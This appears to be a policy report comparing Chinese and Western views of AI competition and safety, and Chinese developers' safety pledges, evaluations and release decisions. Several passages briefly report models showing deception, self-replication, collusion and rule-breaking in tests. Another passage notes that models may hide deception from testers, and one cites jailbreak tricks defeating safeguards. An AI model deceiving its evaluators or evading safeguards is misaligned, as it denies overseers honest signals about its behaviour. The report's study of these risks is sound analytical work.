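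Secrecy is another possible sign of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, concludes that no race to AGI was yet under way. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper when they write that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China has moved somewhat toward such secrecy and controls. Reuters reported that the government had told AI industry leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. At about the same time, however, the heads of several laboratories said that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models.

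Finally, a government can pursue a goal that it doesn't announce, and Qian gives her essay on self-improving AI the subtitle "Without looking like it". But a suspicion that China is hiding its real aim is hard to disprove, because a lack of evidence can always count as good concealment. Looking at what a secret program would need is more useful. With current methods, it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and China is short of those, relies on foreign data centers for the best ones, and has hesitated over a large legal supply. Because of this shortage, Beijing could hide a research team far more easily than a giant training run.

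ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic, and gives the Skeptic the stronger case on government policy. The Believer's best point is that DeepSeek's success may have changed what Chinese officials think is possible. That point has since become stronger, because Chinese models have continued to close the gap with American ones.

### Chinese critics and the security paradox

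Some Chinese scholars reject the idea of a race. Concordia AI summarized several of their essays in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, after Trump's visit in May 2026. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued that talk of a race hides how interconnected AI development is, gives developers incentives that conflict with safety, and amplifies mistrust. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That mistake is more likely if each side assumes the other will do anything to win.

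An incident from July 2025 illustrates her point about mistrust. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how American rhetoric could weaken the Chinese officials and experts whom American safety advocates most want to succeed.

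Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's center on AI governance, said that China and the United States may both become less secure the harder each seeks security through a technological lead, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state takes steps to protect itself and another sees them as a threat and responds in kind.

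An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Countries A and B are each developing a powerful AI system, and each can test it fully or cut testing to move faster. Each country measures its risk in points. The rival's power adds 10 points if the two are level, 2 if the country is ahead, and 25 if it is behind. An accident in either country hurts both, so each program adds accident risk to both countries' totals, 2 points if it is fully tested and 8 if it is rushed.

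| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests fully** | A: 14, B: 14 | A: 35, B: 12 |
| **A cuts testing** | A: 12, B: 35 | A: 26, B: 26 |

If B tests fully, A can lower its own risk from 14 points to 12 by cutting its testing. If B cuts testing, A can lower its risk from 35 points to 26 by doing the same. A therefore cuts testing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 26 points of risk, when they could have had 14 if both had tested fully. This happens even though neither country wanted to threaten the other or was careless about accidents.

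The result changes if a rushed program is more dangerous, adding 12 points instead of 8. If A alone cuts testing, it now faces 16 points, compared with 14 if both are careful, so A would prefer to test fully if it trusted B to do the same. But if B rushes, A faces 39 points by staying careful and 34 by rushing too. With these numbers, A should rush if it thinks there is more than about a 29 percent chance that B will.

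This is why it matters whether the story of the race is true. If B was never rushing but A becomes, say, 40 percent sure that it was, A cuts its testing, B sees this and does the same, and the race becomes real. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears this outcome, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Promises alone would achieve little, because B would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. A needs some way to check B's testing.

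Cai's remedy includes exchanges on safety incidents and on methods for evaluating models, which would address the problem of belief in the second version of the example. She attaches conditions. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessments that the United States defines alone, and she doesn't want AI security to become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The critics of the race also have interests of their own. If Americans came to see the race as a fiction, chip controls would lose one of their main justifications, and China would benefit. That doesn't make Xiao or Cai wrong, just as OpenAI's interest in government support didn't settle whether its warnings were true.

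### How to tell the two kinds of competition apart

A country trying to reach AGI first would make some choices that a country competing on adoption would have little reason to make.

| Sign | If racing to AGI | If competing on adoption | China in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official goals | AGI with a deadline or a budget | Use of AI across industries | Mostly adoption, plus a promise to "explore" AGI |
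| Computing power | Concentrated in a few projects | Spread among companies and regions | No known central program |
| Foreign chips | Buy everything available | Buy if the terms are good | Slow to take H200s, while developers use better chips abroad |
| Secrecy | Closed models and research | Widely shared models | Mostly open, with restrictions under discussion |
| State role | Direction of the leading laboratories | Subsidies and support for users | A stake in DeepSeek, with no public evidence of direction |
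| Company aims | AGI first | Products and customers | Both |

The signs in the first three rows deserve the most weight because they are hard to fake, and they mostly point toward adoption. Local officials' incentives do too. Graylin and colleagues report that the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A governor has more to gain from a hundred factories that use AI than from one laboratory with a slightly better model.

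Secrecy and state ownership are harder to interpret. Beijing might restrict its best models because it wants to win a race, because it fears misuse, or because, like Washington, it wants to stop foreigners from copying them. Pooling the leading companies' chips for one very large training run would be much harder to explain as industrial policy.

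## How do Chinese framings differ from American and European ones?

On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Later that day he met Xi Jinping, who wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

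Trump and Xi disagreed less than those remarks suggest. Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. Xi was asking for coordination between two governments, which is much less than a global regulator. He had gone further at the previous year's APEC summit in South Korea, where he proposed a world AI organization that could set rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting says Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

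Western leaders did not all share Trump's view, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was closer to Xi on international AI rules. The day before Trump spoke, Carney had called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said that international frameworks were overdue, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

### Washington wants to stay ahead

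The US government mainly presents AI as a contest America has to win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared a race for "global dominance". Earlier that year, in February, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to tighten control over their citizens, and that countries working with them would be tying themselves to an authoritarian master. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it opposed drawing lines by ideology, as Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* reports.

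Trump's statements in 2026 were blunter. He said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he has called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. After Xi visited Washington that month, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and didn't want to "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

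Trump may be overstating the lead. Writers at Fudan University cite Stanford's AI Index, which found in March 2026 that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a public leaderboard. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". This evidence isn't conclusive, because a leaderboard score doesn't convert neatly into months and newer models had come out by September.

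Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American position in more detail during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. He said Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He wanted a protocol to keep the strongest models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and spread them worldwide. As the Fudan writers point out, such a protocol restrains third parties and leaves the two governments free to compete. Bessent also disclosed that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models, so Washington is less hands-off than Trump's speech in Shenzhen implied.

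Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" means fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

### The laboratories want a lead so that they can slow down

Several American AI companies take catastrophic risk more seriously than Trump does but also want to keep China behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. On May 14, 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, it published two scenarios for who would lead in AI by 2028. According to a summary by Fudan University writers, Anthropic argued that advanced chips were still essential for training frontier models. It warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export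 controls, renting computing power abroad and training their models on answers from American ones.

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless developers slowed down. He also warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centers, but accepted that a global slowdown would "require cooperation with China". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk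 endorsed the essay.

The two parts of this argument are consistent if a careful developer can use its lead to do more testing. If American laboratories were twelve months ahead, they could add up to twelve months of testing before Chinese models caught up, but with a three-month lead they could add only three. On this reasoning, chip controls give American laboratories more time to work on safety.

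The weak point in this argument is that nobody has to use the lead for safety. A company could use the extra months to build a stronger model, and Trump has said that the United States won't slow down. China would be held back with no assurance that anyone would use the time well. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which was part of what Amodei had asked for, though the timing doesn't show that his essay was the reason.

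### Britain tests models, and the European Union regulates them

Britain's best-known contribution is its AI safety institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The institute can run the same tests on any country's models, and it found that both American and Chinese systems would break rules in its test environments. That makes the British approach easier to share with Beijing than the American one. But Britain is also siding with the United States on supply chains. On November 15, 2026, it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that Chinese state media describe as an attempt to exclude China. No EU country signed the declaration.

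The European Union starts from individual rights. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior, and limits how police may use live facial recognition in public. It also places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public safety or fundamental rights. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. China instead requires chatbots to be registered based on their power to influence or mobilize the public.

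The EU and China also write AI laws differently. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Matt Sheehan described the EU law as one broad regulation graded by risk. Chinese regulators started from particular problems, such as algorithms that could take control of the news agenda away from the Party, and wrote a narrow rule for each. A consultant for China's AI industry alliance called these rules "small incisions". ChatGPT disrupted both methods. The EU had to rethink its draft at a late stage, while China, which had issued its deepfake rules five days before ChatGPT came out, drafted new rules within months. The Chinese method is faster, but it gives companies and citizens fewer general principles to rely on.

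China and the EU agree that the state should impose binding duties on AI companies, an idea Trump rejects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes an American executive who urged the Senate not to copy China's rules. He warned against China's "state-driven" approach, which he contrasted with Europe's "rights driven" and America's "market-driven" ones.

Leach, a Western critic of the AI race, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators kept repeating: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies had to build it to protect American values and the country's lead. She argues that the third idea, which she calls "AI nationalism", makes criticism of the companies look unpatriotic. Her study relied on one coder and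 ends before Trump's second term, so it shows how the argument worked in one committee but not how common it is. The claim that nobody could stop AI has since become less convincing. In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", but three years later heads of the leading companies were themselves asking for a slower pace.

### The positions side by side

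The table gives each position in its most common official or public form.

| Question | Chinese government | US government | Anthropic | Britain and the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which harms come first? | Political content, then cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents | Losing the lead; strong models in criminal hands | Uncontrolled agents; a Chinese lead | Dangerous abilities (Britain); violated rights and systemic risk (EU) |
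| Who causes them? | Hostile forces, criminals, countries that withhold technology, faulty systems | China, criminals and over-eager regulators | Developers who move too fast; autocracies | Mainly those who build and use AI |
| What is the state protecting? | Party rule, social stability, technological independence | American power and prosperity | Time for safety work; the democracies' advantage | Public safety and individual rights |
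| Do development and safety conflict? | No, safety allows faster progress | Yes, if safety means brakes | Yes, at the frontier | Sometimes, so the EU grades duties by risk |
| What is competition for? | Catching up and independence | Winning | A lead from which to slow down | Less central |
| Who should set the rules? | States together, through international bodies | The United States, with no world regulator | Companies and democracies first, then a deal with China | Parliaments (EU); governments with testing institutes (Britain) |

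Chinese officials and scientists rank AI harms differently. The internet regulator and the security minister put political content first. The standards committee now gives more pages to agents, and scientists such as Andrew Yao worry about extinction. American officials also differ. Bessent fears that criminals could use AI to disrupt the financial system, but Trump rarely names a specific harm except losing to China.

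Chinese and Western framings differ on what causes the danger. Amodei counts American developers, including his own company, among the causes. Chinese officials more often blame hostile foreigners, though the standards committee also lists defects in the models. The framings differ most on the state's own use of AI. European law treats government use as a possible source of harm, and Vance accused authoritarian regimes of causing such harm. Chinese official lists leave out the Party's use of AI, and scholars in China could hardly publish on it.

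American politicians differ on what the state should protect. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said at one of the hearings in Leach's study that he wanted AI to strengthen open societies and democracy. Trump talks mostly about growth and power. Both would say they were defending America, but a Chinese negotiator would find Trump's framing easier to accommodate because it does not require China's political system to change.

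**Development and safety.** Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compares AI safety to brakes that let a driver go faster, while Trump treats braking as the way to lose the AI race. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an essay from Tsinghua's security center, CISS, describes China's approach as a balance among innovation, security and development. But Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The Chinese scientists who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence evidently think development and safety can conflict.

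At the White House in September, Xi said that rivalry should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*. That framing suits the country that is behind. He had used harder language at home in 2025, when he told the Politburo to "win superiority" in AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If so, their defensive aims are nearly the same. Americans disagree about the means. Trump has allowed some sales of powerful chips to China, while Anthropic would withhold the best ones.

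Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said before the Shanghai conference of July 2026 that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" (China Daily, 2026). In September, Xi told Trump that their two countries had the capability and responsibility to guide AI. Smaller countries may see some tension between these statements, since the second gives two major powers a special role. The US government's position has a similar problem, because the government rejects global regulation but hopes other countries will adopt American practices.

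### Are Chinese and Western ideas of safety converging?

Some Western observers think the differences in the first row are shrinking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Sheehan makes a narrower claim. He told Colville in 2024 that the Party used to mean mostly ideology, political stability and content when it spoke of AI safety. Over the previous year, he said, official documents had begun to use the term for catastrophic risks as well, so scientists on both sides "might be talking about the same thing". He and Scott Singer found more evidence of this shift in the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, but they expected content control to remain the higher priority.

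Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, thinks much of this convergence is imagined. He points to the standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in March 2025, which require a company to keep at least 2,000 test questions for its chatbot and update them every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's model suggested some programs but added similar praise. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

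Singer and Colville have both interpreted the safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024, so it offers a fair test of their views. The pledge includes *red-teaming*, a term Western developers also use, which means attacking a model with difficult requests to find out where it fails. If Singer is right that the pledge reflects a shared concern with catastrophic risk, the companies should be testing for things like help with weapons or resistance to shutdown. On Colville's reading, a company could keep its promise by running the CAC's 2,000 questions every month.

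The published evidence fits Colville's view better, since CAICT's test results suggest that developers have worked hardest on preventing harmful content. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies may run dangerous-capability tests that they don't publish.

Colville's evidence also has limits. Many of the companies behind the pledge helped write the CAC's standards, so they knew what the regulator meant by safety, but they may have meant more than that in the pledge. The chatbot answers he cites show censorship, which Sheehan and Singer don't dispute. He also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards wrote a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. He offers this as a sign that the standards reflect China's main idea of safety, but it also shows that the same experts can work on both political content and catastrophic risk.

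The framework that followed in September 2025 leaves critical decisions to people, which is harder to reconcile with Colville's earlier article. But Sheehan and Singer don't treat this as politically neutral. They write that the Party fears AI might escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Colville could accept that claim, since it makes Party control the reason for human control.

The reason for a safeguard may not matter much to an engineer, because a switch that reliably stops a runaway agent works the same way in Beijing and in London, whoever it is meant to protect. The two sides could therefore plausibly converge on tests for shutdown, deception and weapons, even if they want them for different reasons. They are very unlikely to converge on tests of content, such as whether a model will discuss Taiwan's democracy, because they lack that common ground. Sheehan and Singer are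 probably right about the direction of Chinese guidance, and Colville is probably right about what Chinese companies have had to do so far in the name of "safety".

### How China answered the calls to slow down

With Amodei's essay, Chinese officials had to respond for the first time to a call for slower development from the heads of the leading American laboratories. They responded almost entirely to the essay's proposals on China. Asked about the essay on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and that all parties should work together, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He didn't say whether China thought development was too fast.

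The state-run press was harsher. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for choking off China's technology and then offering negotiations on American terms. That is partly fair, since Amodei did ask for both restrictions and cooperation. The charge that he wanted China out of global AI governance is harder to reconcile with his statement that slowing down requires China's cooperation. The article acknowledged that runaway technology endangered all of humanity and claimed, without explaining how, that cutting China off would increase the risk of losing control. One possible reason is that developers who don't talk to each other would repeat each other's accidents.

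Chinese experts concentrated on motives. Their main argument is the title of a People's Daily Online article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people see AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". A company in that position can expect government protection, so it has a reason to describe AI that way even if the description is true.

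It is less certain that the Commerce Ministry also criticized the essay. Stan writes that the ministry called it proof of American "technological hegemony". But an Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes the ministry as rejecting a different American claim, that Chinese developers had copied US models. The FBI and two other agencies had made that accusation a few days before the essay, and the ministry may have been responding to them.

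Despite the hostility to Amodei, Beijing was also concerned about AI's dangers. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own list of them. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back others, and called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI's security risks.

Trump attacked the calls for a slowdown that same weekend, and on Monday he described them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Chinese state press also rejected the idea, but because it thought the plan was designed to hurt China. Lee asked the practical question behind the Chinese objection: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

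On September 13, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a personal blog post about the pace of AI that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at it within a year. He kept going because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, which he called a "cruel arms race". He most feared a future in which a few companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had to use weaker systems. He particularly distrusted Anthropic, and wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. Liu shares Leach's concern about corporate power, and his reason for not stopping is close to Amodei's for keeping China behind.

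## Do safety concerns change how Chinese companies build and test models?

Safety concerns appear to have changed what several Chinese developers did in 2026. Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks, Moonshot AI removed hacking material from its training data, and ByteDance set up a separate safety department. Before that, companies had mostly made promises that outsiders couldn't check. The clearest changes concern cyberattacks, and each company had reasons besides safety.

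### What the companies promised

The seventeen companies that made the December 2024 safety pledge agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red-teaming and "alignment checks", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They also promised to fix security vulnerabilities promptly. AI Frontiers notes that the pledge closely resembles the one that developers from several countries made at the AI summit in Seoul earlier that year.

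These clauses don't identify any ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, that would oblige a company to stop, and they don't require companies to publish their test results. The Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but by 2025 none of the Chinese companies among them had kept their commitments, according to AI Frontiers. Signatories elsewhere also complied unevenly.

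CnAISDA, the Chinese network of safety institutions, oversaw an updated version of the commitments in July 2025. Companies now promised to examine more thoroughly how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version joined, but DeepSeek did not sign. DeepSeek has nonetheless reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking ability, without publishing the results. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and when tests are private, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

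### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a much more specific document in the same month. They offer their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt. It has two thresholds for each danger, a *yellow line* that serves as an early warning and a *red line* that marks an intolerable risk. Together they divide models into three zones:

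| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control its release |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

One of the red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Before training a model, a developer would estimate its abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. It would then run tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Monitoring would continue after release.

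The hard part is deciding whether a test score means a model has crossed a risk threshold. A high score on WMDP-Bio shows that a model has knowledge related to weapons, but not that an untrained person could use the model to make a pathogen. Whoever applies the framework has to judge how large that gap is, and a company eager to release its model has an incentive to overestimate it.

The laboratory published its first results alongside the framework. It tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models reached the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models reached it for deception or self-replication.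 The evaluators could not rule out that most models had also reached the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

The tested models were from mid-2025. The reassuring result on hacking was soon outdated, since two Chinese developers were restricting their models' hacking abilities a little over a year later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an updated edition published in February, adds new test scenarios and ways of reducing the risks.

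The evaluators ran tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the work brought China closer to British and American practice in the risks studied and the methods used. AI Frontiers still judged Chinese evaluation work far less mature. A more basic limitation is that Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow the framework.

### How company policies compare

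Many Western developers have a document, usually called a *frontier safety policy*, that sets out in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, which results would trigger tighter safeguards and what those safeguards would be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies include rules on accountability and on updating the policy. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company.

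Having a policy doesn't guarantee much. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for not turning their leaders' fairly explicit statements about existential risk into quantitative safety plans or credible internal controls. So the gap between words and conduct on the most extreme risks is not specific to Chinese companies.

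In the next edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five companies completed the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, so a company that tests in private and publishes nothing will tend to score badly. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of how they test. The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, which may influence what it chooses to grade.

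Testing the models themselves avoids part of this problem. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published results, summarized by Concordia AI, for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium and four lower. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

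Those are weak defenses for companies that had promised red-teaming a year earlier. The focus of Chinese testing may be one reason. In the same report, CAICT observed that Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. Z.ai seems to have remained behind on safety in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an evaluation that put the company's GLM-5.2 only months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety.

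According to Ding, CAICT invited companies to register their models for another round of tests in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to take part, but if registration is voluntary, companies that expect a bad result can stay away.

### A place in the emergency system

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose making frontier safety policies compulsory through China's existing emergency response system. The country's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025, the new national emergency plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention.

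The first two phases correspond to the two halves of a frontier safety policy. A developer prepares by publishing its tests, thresholds and planned safeguards. It then monitors by running those tests at set intervals, so that a rising score gives early warning. The proposal targets catastrophes that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

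The proposal would build on an approach that officials already accept. TC260 used the same four phases in its 2025 guidelines for AI incidents, so a ministry could add dangerous-capability tests without creating a new institution. The proposal also cites foreign precedents. California has required large developers to publish and follow such a policy since January 2026, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice asks for similar documents.

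The weak point is who sets the thresholds. Companies that write their own can set them too high to matter, while the state would need experts who can tell when a model has crossed one. Neither option gives anyone the power to halt a project. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has separately proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend high-risk AI development. Concordia AI reports that he wants strict conditions for using it.

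### What Concordia's risk monitor measures

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks how models change over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four dangers. Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the increase over the previous year in the highest risk index that any model had reached:

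| Danger | Rise in the highest risk index |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber offense | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

The index weighs what a model can do against how well its safeguards work, so the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices despite being among the most capable. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, including in cyber offense. New models rarely become less capable, so better safeguards probably explain most of those declines. This is some of the best evidence that Chinese developers were improving their models' safety before the events of 2026.

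Suppose such an index multiplies a model's ability score by the share of dangerous requests that get past its safeguards. In an invented example, a model that scores 60 for ability and lets through 10 percent of these requests gets an index of 6. If its successor scores 75 and lets through 30 percent, its index is 22.5, almost four times as high, although ability rose by only a quarter. Readers need to see both components, because tighter safeguards would reduce the share of dangerous requests that get through but might not change the model's ability.

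The table shows the highest index reached so far. A single careless developer can raise that figure, and it can never fall, even if every new model is safer than the last. The percentages also come from different tests, so they don't show that loss of control became more dangerous than chemical weapons.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that misuse safeguards were improving in the first quarter while "loss-of-control safety" had stagnated. Misuse safeguards stop a model from helping a person do harm, while loss-of-control safety concerns what the model does by itself. The split makes sense because developers can train a model to refuse a list of dangerous requests, much as Chinese companies already train models to refuse political ones. It is harder to train a model not to deceive its testers, because a model that has learned to hide its deception also appears to have improved. Concordia's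 monitor covers developers worldwide, so Chinese regulation can explain only part of the split.

Concordia AI launched the second version of the platform on July 19 and reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise was much steeper than in 2025. Some of it may come from changes to the platform, since new tests can move an index even when the models stay the same. Running the new version on the older models would show how much.

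The index may also be too low for open-weight models, because a refusal rate measured on the original model is weak evidence of how copies behave once users have removed the safeguards. A Qwen model and a Claude model with the same index may therefore pose quite different risks.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would delay the public release of the weights for its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had developed this ability by training the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only vetted security partners could use the model's most sensitive features.

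Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which quotes him, also reports that Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

Z.ai then released the weights under a license that lets others use and modify them freely. Its partners had a two-week head start, but after that the restrictions did not bind anyone who ran a copy of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organizations to register before using their strongest models for finding exploits.

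Official pressure is a plausible motive. Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance had attended government talks earlier in the summer about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). The Commerce Ministry was reportedly leading the talks. But two weeks would be unlikely to satisfy a ministry that wanted to keep a model from foreigners. Officials had also allowed the open release of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes from this that they did not see an unacceptable risk.

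The delay was also good publicity. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, and a warning that the model is dangerously good at hacking supports that claim. The delay probably took the form it did because Z.ai was imitating American staged releases, on a shorter schedule that suits a company that publishes its weights. Z.ai's internal plans could show how much safety mattered. The delay was a real safety decision if the plans specified a test result that would have extended the two weeks, but it was closer to a product launch with early access if the release date was fixed from the start.

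### Moonshot removes hacking data

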